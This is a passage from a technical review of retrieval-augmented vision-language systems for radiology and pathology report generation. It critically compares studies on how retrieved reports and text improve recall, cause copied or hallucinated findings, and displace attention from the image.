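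Another safeguard is to vary the number of retrieved reports. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) describes a pathology system from a team called MTS that goes down the list of similar cases and stops when similarity drops by more than a set threshold from one case to the next. A language model with 8 billion parameters then chooses the organ, the procedure and the tissue diagnosis by majority vote. Voting protects against one badly matched report, but it could also suppress a rare diagnosis that appears in only one retrieved case.

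A frozen vision-language model can still copy from the retrieved reports even when it also receives the new image. Of the reports that Idoko and colleagues generated this way, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that came from the retrieved text and did not appear in the reference.

### Checking a draft with yes-or-no questions

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, return to the image after the draft exists. Their method, Visual RAG, has five steps:

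1. BiomedCLIP embeds the new X-ray, and a search returns the five most similar stored images with their reports.
2. A vision-language model writes a draft report.
3. A text-analysis program lists every disease named in the draft or in the retrieved reports.
4. For each disease, the vision-language model receives the five images and reports, followed by the new X-ray, and answers yes or no to whether the patient has it. Chu and colleagues call this entity probing.
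5. A text-only model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the draft to agree with the answers. Its prompt attributes the draft to a junior radiologist and the answers to a senior one.

The list in step 3 includes diseases from the retrieved reports, so the method can restore a finding that the draft omitted. This also makes other patients' diseases candidates, and the reports that mention those diseases are in the prompt when the model answers.

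Chu and colleagues first tested the probing on its own, with 9,411 questions about 385 diseases from MIMIC-CXR. They used Llama-2 to extract the correct answers from the radiologists' reports, and tested RadFM, a model that can take several images at once. The first three columns of the table come from the paper. The last two show the number of errors for every 1,000 diseases that are present, calculated from the paper's precision and recall on the assumption that these pool all the questions.

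| RadFM's input | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Missed diseases | False "yes" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New X-ray only | 0.921 | 0.206 | 0.381 | 794 | 18 |
| With five reports | 0.760 | 0.943 | 0.711 | 57 | 298 |
| With five reports and their images | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.721 | 80 | 275 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 0.790 | 0.921 | 0.751 | 79 | 245 |

Without retrieval, RadFM hardly ever answered "yes", so it missed most diseases but was usually right when it named one. With retrieval through Visual RAG, it missed far fewer, but 23% of its "yes" answers were wrong, up from 8%. It produced about 15 times as many false findings on this test, despite the promise of fewer hallucinations in the paper's title. This may be a good trade overall, because RadFM alone was nearly useless as a detector, but the F1 score does not show the trade-off.

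The printed F1 scores are not the harmonic means of the printed precision and recall, which would be 0.337, 0.842, 0.838 and 0.850, from top to bottom. Chu and colleagues may have averaged in some other way that they do not explain. The difference affects the paper's main comparison. Adding the images to the reports raises the printed F1 score by 0.010 but lowers the harmonic mean by 0.003.

Another of their tests makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. They gave RadFM the five similar images without any reports, and the published F1 still rose from 0.381 to 0.705. Five unlabelled X-rays contain very little information about whether the new patient has a condition such as pneumothorax. A likelier explanation is that the longer prompt made RadFM answer yes more often. A test with five random images would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. Reports mattered much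 more on the second dataset, MultiCaRe, which covers many medical specialties. F1 was 0.735 with images alone, 0.901 with reports alone and 0.920 with both.

Many vision-language models were trained on one image at a time and may confuse the new X-ray with the retrieved ones. Chu and colleagues designed three fine-tuning tasks to prevent this. In the first, the model sees up to five images and one report and must say which image the report describes. In the second, it sees several images and writes the report for the one it is told to focus on. For both tasks, the chosen report must have at least one disease label that none of the others has, since otherwise it might fit several images equally well. The third task gives the model a new image, its retrieved cases and a question, as in actual use. Fine-tuning on all three tasks raised RadFM's reported F1 from 0.721 to 0.751.

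They also applied the tasks to LLaVA-1.5, after training it on about 100,000 single X-rays. Precision fell from 0.953 to 0.897 and recall rose from 0.475 to 0.944, a much better trade-off than RadFM's. However, the paper reports no test of the fully trained LLaVA without retrieved cases, so some of the improvement could come from practice with yes-or-no questions, which the first round of training on reports did not provide.

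In the only comparison on whole reports, rewriting the drafts raised RadGraph F1 from 0.163 to 0.194, and from 0.102 to 0.118 on a stricter version that also requires the relations to match. The scores remain low, but the first gain is substantial, at 19% in relative terms. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because Chu and colleagues did not rewrite any drafts using answers obtained without retrieved cases. Questioning can also help without retrieval. For example, *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025) describes a method that asks a model yes-or-no questions about a CT scan and adds the positive answers to the draft. In one case, this added an enlarged, calcified prostate that the draft had missed.

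### Revision by several models

*MARCH* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies revision to chest CT and organises it like a hospital department. A "resident" model drafts a report from the scan. Several "fellow" models, all versions of GPT, each revise the draft using three retrieved cases, and an "attending" model merges their versions. The fellows then either agree with the merged report or request corrections, and the attending model updates it until it judges the report stable or reaches a round limit.

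On 1,564 test scans, F1 over 18 abnormalities rose from 0.219 for the resident's draft to 0.399 for the final report. The best competing system scored 0.253. One round of revision by a single model was enough to reach 0.332. Switching among four GPT versions changed the final score by less than 0.01.

The fellows receive the draft and the retrieved reports but not the scan, so they can find contradictions between the two texts but can't check the scan to resolve them. The improvement must come from information in the retrieved reports or from better editing, but it is unclear which, because Lin and colleagues did not test revision without retrieval. One of their retrievers predicts the 18 abnormalities from the scan and finds reports with a similar profile, which might give the fellows information about the patient. The final score measures the same 18 abnormalities, so the retrieved reports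 may mainly be a way of adding the classifier's predictions to the text.

### Whether to show the retrieved images

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should be given the retrieved images as well as the reports. Patients who look similar can still differ, and comparing their images helps the model determine which parts of a retrieved report apply. They mention an earlier experiment by another group in which adding images made results worse, which they attribute to the models' inability to reason over several images.

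In *HeteroRAG*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a larger system and found that the images made results worse. HeteroRAG searches about 2.7 million image-report pairs from radiology, ophthalmology and pathology, using a separate encoder for each field. It also searches research articles, Wikipedia, medical books, clinical guidelines and a database of medical terms. These sources need different search phrases, so a trained model reads the image and the question and writes queries for each source. A larger model, Lingshu-32B, created the training examples for this model by generating queries and judging whether the resulting documents supported the correct answer. Lingshu-32B's judgements agreed with medical researchers' in 83.6% of 500 cases.

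The answering model, usually Lingshu-7B, is then fine-tuned on preference pairs, using an extension of the method from an earlier system, MMed-RAG. Some pairs come from questions that the model gets right only with the retrieved material, and others from questions that it gets wrong only because of that material. A third kind of pair uses an unrelated image. If the model still answers correctly with the unrelated image, but fails when the retrieved text is also removed, it must have taken the answer from the text. Training then teaches it to prefer that answer with the right image over the same answer with the unrelated one.

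The table shows percent accuracy on three sets of medical questions not used in training. To test retrieved images, Chen and colleagues trained a version of the system that receives them. At test time, they blurred or blacked out the retrieved images without retraining the system.

| Version of Lingshu-7B | Radiology | Ophthalmology | Pathology | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no retrieval | 74.92 | 80.83 | 49.27 | 68.34 |
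| Ordinary fine-tuning, no retrieval | 75.00 | 82.17 | 63.85 | 73.67 |
| HeteroRAG with retrieval switched off | 74.33 | 80.58 | 49.85 | 68.25 |
| HeteroRAG | 80.42 | 86.00 | 72.89 | 79.77 |
| HeteroRAG with retrieved images | 77.58 | 84.33 | 73.76 | 78.56 |
| The same, images blurred | 78.92 | 85.25 | 72.59 | 78.92 |
| The same, images blacked out | 80.42 | 85.00 | 72.01 | 79.14 |

Adding the images lowered average accuracy by 1.21 points. Blurring them recovered part of the loss and blacking them out recovered more, which suggests that the visual detail itself interfered with the model's answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the images mostly repeat what the reports already contain. The evidence is strongest in radiology, where adding the images led to 34 fewer correct answers out of 1,200 and blacking them out reversed the entire loss. In pathology, adding the images led to three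 more correct answers out of 343, a difference too small to be meaningful.

The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to, because they used different questions and retrieved material. Chu and colleagues asked whether single diseases were present, while Chen and colleagues asked broader questions and also supplied passages from textbooks and guidelines. Chu and colleagues also trained their models to tell several images apart, which raised the printed F1 by 0.030, more than the images had. HeteroRAG's preference fine-tuning does not include this training. Retrieved images may help only models trained this way, but neither team compared reports written with and without the images. On present evidence, any benefit from showing them is small.

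HeteroRAG's test with retrieval switched off is more informative than most comparisons in this field. Without retrieved material, its fine-tuned model was no better than the original, so the system's advantage depends on the material it retrieves for each question. However, ordinary fine-tuning without any retrieval raised the average by 5.3 points, nearly half of HeteroRAG's gain of 11.4. Most of that 5.3-point gain came from the pathology set, where DoLa, a method that only changes how the model picks its next word, also raised accuracy from 49.27 to 66.76. HeteroRAG's gains of about five points in radiology and ophthalmology are therefore better evidence for retrieval than its 24-point gain in pathology.

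These gains also depended more on documents than on reports. Removing the documents lowered radiology accuracy to 74.17, slightly below the original model's, while removing the reports lowered it to 75.08.

### Models trained to write with retrieved reports

When writing reports on MIMIC-CXR, HeteroRAG raised Lingshu-7B's RaTEScore, a measure of agreement on medical content, from 53.30 to 60.73, compared with 56.86 for a version of FactMM-RAG using the same model and collection. On the Indiana University collection of chest X-rays, it raised the score from 57.95 to 65.92, but beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in progress instead of one, reached 65.31 without retrieval. Beam search lowered the score on MIMIC-CXR, so it doesn't explain the gain there. Chen and colleagues give no report-writing scores for HeteroRAG with retrieval switched off.

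A system for chest CT does include that test. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, argue that the embeddings of CT scans are too crude to support a detailed report. In one widely used encoder, two of 512 dimensions account for 90% of the variation between scans. Their system, AdaRAG-CT, compensates by retrieving individual sentences while it writes. When the model emits a special marker, the following happens:

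1. The model writes its next sentence provisionally.
2. The system uses that sentence to search about 572,000 sentences from past reports, sorted by organ.
3. It deletes the provisional sentence and adds three retrieved ones to the model's input.
4. The model writes the sentence again.

To teach the model when to search, Liang and colleagues marked the sentences in real reports that were hardest for an earlier version to predict. For 70% of the training reports, they supplied the model with sentences retrieved using the true sentence as the query. For the rest, they supplied the results of a realistic search, so that the model trained on both good and imperfect material.

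On 2,987 scans, AdaRAG-CT had an F1 of 0.480 over 18 abnormalities, compared with 0.455 for the basic model, and both precision and recall improved. The trained model scored 0.462 with retrieval switched off, so the retrieved sentences account for 0.018 of the difference. When the system searched at fixed intervals, searching too often reduced F1, to 0.453 at the shortest interval. A longer interval gave 0.494, which was better than letting the model decide when to search, though the wording was less like the radiologists'.

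Searching with text partly avoids the weakness of image embeddings. For the lungs, the overlap between the retrieved cases' abnormalities and the patient's was 0.563 when the query was a paragraph from the real report and 0.351 when it was the image. But a new patient has no real report, so the query is a sentence the model has drafted. If that sentence wrongly mentions a nodule, the search will tend to return more sentences about nodules. Liang and colleagues also point out that the collection and the test scans come from the same institution, which may make the method appear to work better than it would elsewhere.

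The most direct comparison of retrieval with an alternative is in *PerFact* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers brain MRI. The team gave a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three slices from each examination, which can contain several hundred. Separate 3D models analysed the whole examination and condensed their results into one sentence of facts, such as the side, lobe and probable type of a tumour. The team trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different additions to the prompt and tested each on 130 reports. F1 here measures agreement on clinical terms.

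| Added to the images | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.644 |
| Retrieved medical knowledge | 0.639 |
| Retrieved reports on similar cases | 0.718 |
| Predicted facts about the scan | 0.775 |
| Predicted facts and retrieved reports | 0.760 |
| True facts (an oracle) | 0.879 |

In PerFact, retrieved reports on their own raised recall from 0.619 to 0.736 and precision from 0.671 to 0.701. Both gains are larger than the 0.01 gap that PerFact treats as a tie, a threshold it set low because repeated training runs differed so little. When the model already had facts about the actual scan, adding the reports made the result slightly worse.

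The team concludes that retrieved reports contribute the form of a report and not its content. The evidence does not fully support this, because the score counts clinical terms. The search also used the sentence of predicted facts as its query and considered only cases from the same disease family. The retrieved reports may therefore have indirectly passed on what the image analysis found about the patient, as may also have happened with MARCH, but stating those findings directly worked better.

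The team also trained the model to answer yes-or-no questions about the scans. Without this training, every version performed close to chance, whatever the prompt contained. This is another reason to be unsure how much of LLaVA's improvement under Visual RAG came from the retrieved cases.

Other systems try to control the retrieved material inside the network. In pathology, *Historical Report Guided Bi-modal Concurrent Learning for Pathology Report Generation* (Zhang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) retrieves knowledge only for the parts of a slide that the model attends to most. For chest X-rays, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* presents RG-MVR, which has three components. The first retrieves reports and reduces the influence of any content that the image supports poorly. The second sets the weights of the image and the retrieved evidence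 for each patient. The third predicts whether the report should mention each finding and, if so, whether the finding is present, absent or uncertain, and passes these predictions to the text generator.

On MIMIC-CXR, adding only the retrieval component raised CheXbert F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also raised the automatically measured hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. F1 rose because the gain in recall outweighed a loss of precision, as in Visual RAG. With all three components, F1 was 0.483 and the hallucination rate was 39.1%, the best results of the versions tested. The reduction in hallucination depended heavily on how the team trained the system. Training balances two goals, matching the wording and getting the findings right. When the team fixed this balance instead of letting the system learn it, the hallucination rate was 48.1%.

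RG-MVR is also one of the few such systems whose reports physicians have checked. Two physicians reviewed reports on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. They found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in each of the basic model's 22 reports and in 20 of RG-MVR's. Invented comparisons with earlier examinations, the problem Ramesh and colleagues had tackled four years before, fell from 20 reports to 9, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures fell from 15 to 7. The review was exploratory and not designed as a blinded study, and the team could not confirm exactly which files the physicians had seen. The physicians also compared the basic model with the complete system, so their findings do not isolate the effect of retrieval.

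Automatic scores for the same 22 examinations were very poor. CheXbert F1 was 0.099 for the basic model, 0.071 for RG-MVR and 0.049 for RG-MVR without retrieval, but the sample is too small to rank the three. When the team replaced the system's predicted findings with the correct ones from the radiologists' reports, F1 rose to 0.462. Most of the error at the new hospital therefore seems to have come from misjudging which findings were present, and the retrieved reports did little to correct it.

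## How retrieved text can override the image

The usual pipeline doesn't check a retrieved report against the new X-ray, so an unsuitable report does harm unless the vision-language model disregards it. In September 2026, Idoko and colleagues tested how well one model does this by giving it the same X-rays with reports on similar patients, with deliberately unsuitable reports, and with no reports.

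### The same X-rays under three conditions

The team took 500 chest X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR and divided them by patient into a retrieval collection of 400 and a test set of 100. They used a frozen LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters as the generator, so it had no training in how to treat retrieved reports. In ordinary retrieval, the prompt included the three reports that BiomedCLIP ranked most similar to the X-ray. In mismatched retrieval, it included three reports that shared none of the patient's conditions.

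CheXbert labelled the findings in every report. A retrieval-induced hallucination is a finding that appears in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the radiologist's report on the patient.

| | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Mismatched retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with any unsupported finding (of 100) | 32 | 80 | 98 |
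| Reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination (of 100) | 0 | 76 | 98 |
| Omission rate | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Ordinary retrieval doubled the clinical score. In 55 of the 100 cases, it led the model to include a true finding it had missed on its own, but it also raised the number of reports with an unsupported finding from 32 to 80. F1 still rose because the recovered findings outweighed the false ones, as in Visual RAG. Idoko and colleagues worry most about healthy patients in places with few radiologists to check the drafts, where a false finding can lead to unnecessary scans and referrals.

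The omission rate barely changed, and the team concludes that LLaVA misses most findings with or without retrieval, but they don't define the rate. The hallucination rates count reports, so the omission rate may count reports that leave out at least one finding. A report that recovered two findings and missed a third would still count as an omission. This reading fits the 55 improved cases better. If the model missed 74% of all findings, a pooled F1 of 0.402 would require a precision of about 0.89, which is hardly possible when 80 reports contain a false finding.

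When the retrieved reports did not match the image, F1 fell to about a fifth of what it was without retrieval. The omission rate stayed about the same, so the drop probably came more from added false findings than from missed true ones.

### Chance overlap and copied text

Without retrieval, the rate of retrieval-induced hallucination is zero by definition. Three full reports mention many findings, so a model could also invent one of them by coincidence. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports LLaVA wrote without retrieval with the reports it would have received through retrieval. An unsupported finding in LLaVA's report matched one in the retrieved reports in 18 of 100 cases, both for the ordinary retrieved reports and for the mismatched ones. The observed rates with retrieval, 76 and 98 in 100, are four to five times as high.

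This baseline is probably somewhat low. Only 32 of the reports written without retrieval had an unsupported finding that could match, and 18 of them did. If a longer prompt made LLaVA name more diseases regardless of the prompt's content, chance matches would rise too.

Copied text is stronger evidence that the retrieved reports influenced the output. With ordinary retrieval, 95% of the generated reports contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in the retrieved reports but not in the radiologist's. The share was 100% with mismatched retrieval and 0% without retrieval, so stock phrases can't explain the overlap. With ordinary retrieval, the longest copied run in each report had a median length of 17 words and a maximum of 70.

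Many of the copied passages describe findings specific to one patient. One reads "right sided PICC line tip is in the cavoatrial junction", which gives the position of a catheter that runs from an arm vein to the heart. Others mention "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT" and an absent right breast. In each case, LLaVA attributed another patient's device, illness or surgery to the current patient.

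Study 51856263 shows the effect on a single X-ray. The radiologist's report mentions no disease, and LLaVA reported none when given only the image. With ordinary retrieval, it reported a lung lesion that appeared only in the retrieved reports. With mismatched retrieval, it reported six findings that the patient did not have. In 67 of the 100 cases, LLaVA's report had no unsupported findings without retrieval but at least one with mismatched reports.

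A model that rarely reports any disease will often be right about a normal film, so LLaVA's correct answer on study 51856263 isn't evidence that it read the film well. The answer does show that LLaVA had no firm reading of the image to weigh against the retrieved text.

### Why normal X-rays retrieve abnormal reports

For 24 of the 28 test X-rays with no disease label, the system retrieved at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to BiomedCLIP's embeddings, which reflect anatomy and the way the film was taken more than disease. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that BiomedCLIP's similarity scores agreed with a radiologist's judgments of similarity no better than chance, which supports this explanation.

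But the composition of the collection probably matters as much. The paper doesn't give the share of normal reports in it. If the share was 28%, as in the test set, three reports picked at random would all be normal only about 2% of the time, or for fewer than one of the 28 X-rays. BiomedCLIP retrieved three normal reports for four of the X-rays, and its top-ranked report was normal for 13 (46%). The embeddings therefore seem to carry some information about disease, but not enough to find three normal reports for most of the X-rays in a mostly abnormal collection. Idoko and colleagues advise hospitals to watch the proportion of normal studies in a collection, and warn that a site with only a few hundred past reports would face the same problem.

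Discarding retrieved reports with low similarity scores, as in the general scheme of Abootorabi and colleagues, would not have been an effective safeguard in this experiment. The highest similarity score averaged slightly more in cases with a retrieval-induced hallucination (0.9439) than in the others (0.9413). When the team divided the cases into four equal groups by similarity, the hallucination rates from the least to the most similar group were 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.84. All the highest scores fell between 0.860 and 0.979, a narrow range in which to set a threshold.

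The team had planned a module that would weight each retrieved report by its similarity to the image. After this result they did not build it, and looked for a better signal instead. They calculated which findings would remain in the retrieved reports under several filters, without generating any new reports. The alternative to similarity was agreement between the patient's conditions $A$ and those in the retrieved report $B$,

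$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the patient has edema and pleural effusion and the retrieved report lists pleural effusion and pneumonia, one of the three conditions appears in both, so $J$ is 0.33. That report would pass a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.4.

| Filter | Reports kept per case | Unsupported findings left per case | Share of true findings covered | Normal X-rays left with no abnormal report |
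| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 13 of 28 |
| $J$ at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 28 of 28 |
| $J$ at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 28 of 28 |
| No condition the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the filter removed 61% of the unsupported findings and kept all the useful coverage. But it is an oracle, because it took the patient's conditions from the radiologist's report, which doesn't exist yet when a real system has to write one. When the team used LLaVA's own report on the image instead, the filter failed. Coverage fell to 0.16 because that report omitted so much. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "predicted pathology agreement", but the 61% figure comes from true labels.

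Even as an oracle result, this is less impressive than it looks because, as Idoko and colleagues acknowledge, filtering by agreement with the true report reduces disagreement with it almost by definition. Much the same applies to coverage, since removing a retrieved report that shares no condition with the patient cannot reduce it. The comparison at about one report per case is more informative. Filtering by agreement left about a third as many unsupported findings as filtering by similarity and covered more of the true ones. The team next plans to predict the patient's conditions with a dedicated X-ray classifier. MARCH already retrieves CT reports by predicted abnormalities, though Lin and colleagues did not measure whether this reduces copying.

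### How far the result extends

Idoko and colleagues call their study a pilot. The 100 test examinations come from only 27 patients, so they provide less evidence than examinations of 100 different patients would. The retrieval collection is much smaller than the 125,417 reports that FactMM-RAG searches, and a larger one would probably contain better matches. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old general-purpose model with no specialised training in radiology. These limits cast little doubt on the copying, which is nearly universal in the sample, but they are reasons not to treat the 76% as the rate for medical systems in general.

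Training can change how a generator uses its sources. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA models with retrieved reports in the input, and the models scored well above the poor reports they received. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, physicians found fewer invented comparisons with earlier examinations in reports from the trained system, RG-MVR, than in those from the basic model. Slightly fewer RG-MVR reports contained any error, but that difference was well within chance (P = 0.500).

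Retrieved text can also remove false findings. *Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025) describes a general-purpose model that uses similar past examples to answer questions about wounds. It wrongly asserted or overstated infection in 31 of 93 answers without retrieval and in 6 with it. Without retrieval, that model over-reported disease, while LLaVA usually missed it. In both experiments, retrieval moved the answers away from the model's bias. Whether this helps probably depends on how well the retrieved cases fit the patient.

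### When the patient's own text contradicts the X-ray

In a separate experiment from May 2026, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues used text about the patient instead of retrieved cases. They asked eight models whether a chest X-ray was normal or abnormal. Six were open models (Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5, Janus-Pro, Llama 3.2, and two versions of Google's medical model MedGemma), and the other two were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test used 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, half normal and half with exactly one of five conditions.

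The team took each X-ray and its clinical text, then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. After a text swap, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the image. After an image swap, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the original text, so a high score on image swaps means the model ignored the new image.

| Accuracy | Matching pair | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
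| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The paper also reports a flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Swapping the text produced flip rates from 31.3% for Janus-Pro to 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 at 61.9%. Swapping the image produced rates between 2.0% and 15.5%. The paper's accuracy figures imply higher flip rates for swapped text than it reports. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 78% of its correct answers must have become wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, the minimum is 80%.

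The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, behaved almost as if they had no image. When every text pointed the wrong way, they scored about 17%, as would a reader who used only the text and was right 83% of the time when the texts pointed the right way. Instructing the models to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference.

Following the text may not have been a mistake. The text alone gave 83% accuracy and the image alone at most 68%, so a sensible reader would usually side with the text too. Restrepo and colleagues describe this text as clinical history in some places and as a report of the radiological findings in others. If it included the findings, the models could have read the answer there, especially since the labels also came from the reports. A radiologist who noticed a conflict between the text and the image would question it, but the prompt allowed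 only "Yes" or "No".

The results also don't carry over directly to retrieval. The text in this test is presented as being about the patient, whereas a retrieved report is about someone else, which can be stated in the prompt. The team's second experiment is closer to retrieval. GPT-5 wrote up to five earlier reports for each patient, including a brain MRI, a knee X-ray and a contradictory earlier chest X-ray. The earlier reports were all normal if the current film was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. With all five reports, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71. GPT-5 fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85.

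The models that followed swapped text most closely were also the best at ignoring unrelated text, so they might copy far less from other patients' reports than LLaVA-1.5 did in Idoko and colleagues' study. Restrepo and colleagues did not test this, and the earlier reports they used were synthetic.

### Whether the models use the image at all

A model that gets little information from the image will usually follow the retrieved text when the two conflict. The results from 2026 vary considerably by model and question.

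Accuracy without the image is a common test, but it partly measures the model's default answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) showed models a photograph of a cat and asked whether a finding was present. Three models that do use X-rays said "no" whenever they answered, so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were "no". The team's main test therefore replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The answer should change if the new X-ray has the opposite label for the finding, and stay the same otherwise.

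In one test, eight open systems were asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, said yes to every question it answered. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when given an X-ray with the opposite label and 13.6% when the label stayed the same, so its answers did not follow the finding. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 did use the image. They changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the label was reversed and 22% to 26% when it stayed the same. Still, about half of their correct answers did not change when the X-ray should have reversed them.

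Language habits can explain at most part of the problem, because a simple classifier that received only the image changed just 59.5% of its correct answers when the label was reversed. Much of the problem must therefore lie in reading the image or in the labels, which a program extracted from the reports. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

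The models' confidence didn't help identify which answers relied on the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence, the three multimodal models that use the image changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers. They were slightly less confident in those answers than in the ones that stayed the same. Covering the region is an imperfect test because the rest of the film often contains clues too. It changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13.3% of another's.

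Zafar and colleagues replaced each image in medical and general benchmarks with a very similar one from an item that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on the general ones. This difference is hard to interpret. The original answer may still be correct for the new image, because the item it came from may have asked a different question. If a model starts with low accuracy on medical questions, its accuracy also has less room to fall.

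They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for changing its answer when such a similar image replaced the original. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. The share of cases in which the model was wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. But the trained model gave the same answer to the real and scrambled images 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8%, the opposite of what the training was meant to achieve.

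How much the image matters also depends on the question. *PathoJev* (2026) reports that a pathology model with 9 billion parameters lost 6.7 to 35.5 points on seven of eight benchmarks when the image was missing, but did slightly better without it on the eighth, a set of 90 questions. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on surgical images scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it on questions about the surgeon's action, while questions about spatial relations required the image. According to *PSF-Med* (2026), MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with and without the image 84% to 89% of the time. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images.

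Prompt wording can matter when the visual evidence is missing. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model answered rather than declining in 88% of cases, usually naming basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt first asked it to describe the visible features, it declined in 72%. Asking for a description worked much better than telling models to trust the image, but the test involved no conflicting text.

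### How text displaces the image inside the model

A language model combines its inputs through attention heads, small components that each decide how much to draw on every earlier token. A head gives token $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so adding text reduces the weight on everything already in the context. Suppose an X-ray takes up 256 tokens and the instruction 44, and a head scores every token equally. The image then gets 85% of the weight. If the retriever adds 700 tokens of reports, the image's share falls to 26%, even if the reports are irrelevant.

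*When RAG Hurts* (2026) found that image tokens received 12.1% to 41.1% less attention after retrieval. Within the image, attention also moved from the important regions towards the background. *When Language Overrules* (2025) found that general multimodal models favour text over images even without retrieval, usually more so in their deeper layers.

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, separated the two effects. Besides the image's total share of attention, they computed how concentrated that attention was. If $\hat{a}_i$ is image token $i$'s share of the attention on the image and $n$ is the number of image tokens, the sharpness is

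$$S = 1 + \frac{\sum_i \hat{a}_i \log \hat{a}_i}{\log n}.$$

The sharpness of attention on the image is 1 if all of that attention falls on one patch and 0 if it is spread evenly. A longer prompt automatically reduces the image's total share of attention but doesn't necessarily reduce sharpness. In the tests, both the share and the sharpness fell.

The chest X-ray part of the study is close to a best case for retrieval, because the five reports given to MedGemma-4B always included the patient's own true report, placed in the middle. Its average score for clinical findings rose only from 63.76 to 66.33. Retrieval corrected 28.00% of the model's wrong reports but introduced errors into 13.56% of its correct ones. Jung and Wang present such errors as harm from perfectly accurate context, but in this test the other four retrieved reports described other patients and may have caused some of the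 harm.

MedGemma's wording overlapped most with the end of the retrieved text, and its accuracy was highest when the relevant evidence was in the last fifth. Some answers may therefore have been correct only because the right report happened to be where the model copies from.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, attention to the image was equally strong and equally sharp whether retrieval led to a right answer or turned a right answer into a wrong one. Jung and Wang infer that even the successes did not come from the image. But the result could also mean that the strength and sharpness of attention are poor guides to what determines the answer, since a small weight on the right patch of the image may be enough.

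*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added a false sentence to medical image questions. The 4-billion-parameter version of Hulu-Med, a medical model, followed the sentence 33.3% of the time when it opened the prompt, 44.6% when it came just before the question, and 98.2% when it came just before the answer. The 14-billion-parameter version followed it much less often, at 13.8%, 10.6% and 24.2% for the same three positions.

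To find where the false sentence takes over, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the same image and question without the false sentence and stored its internal state at each layer.
2. They ran it again with the sentence, replaced the state of one layer at a time with the stored one, and measured how far the answer moved back towards the original.
3. Within the layers that mattered, they switched off single heads and selected those whose loss weakened the false sentence without harming ordinary answers.

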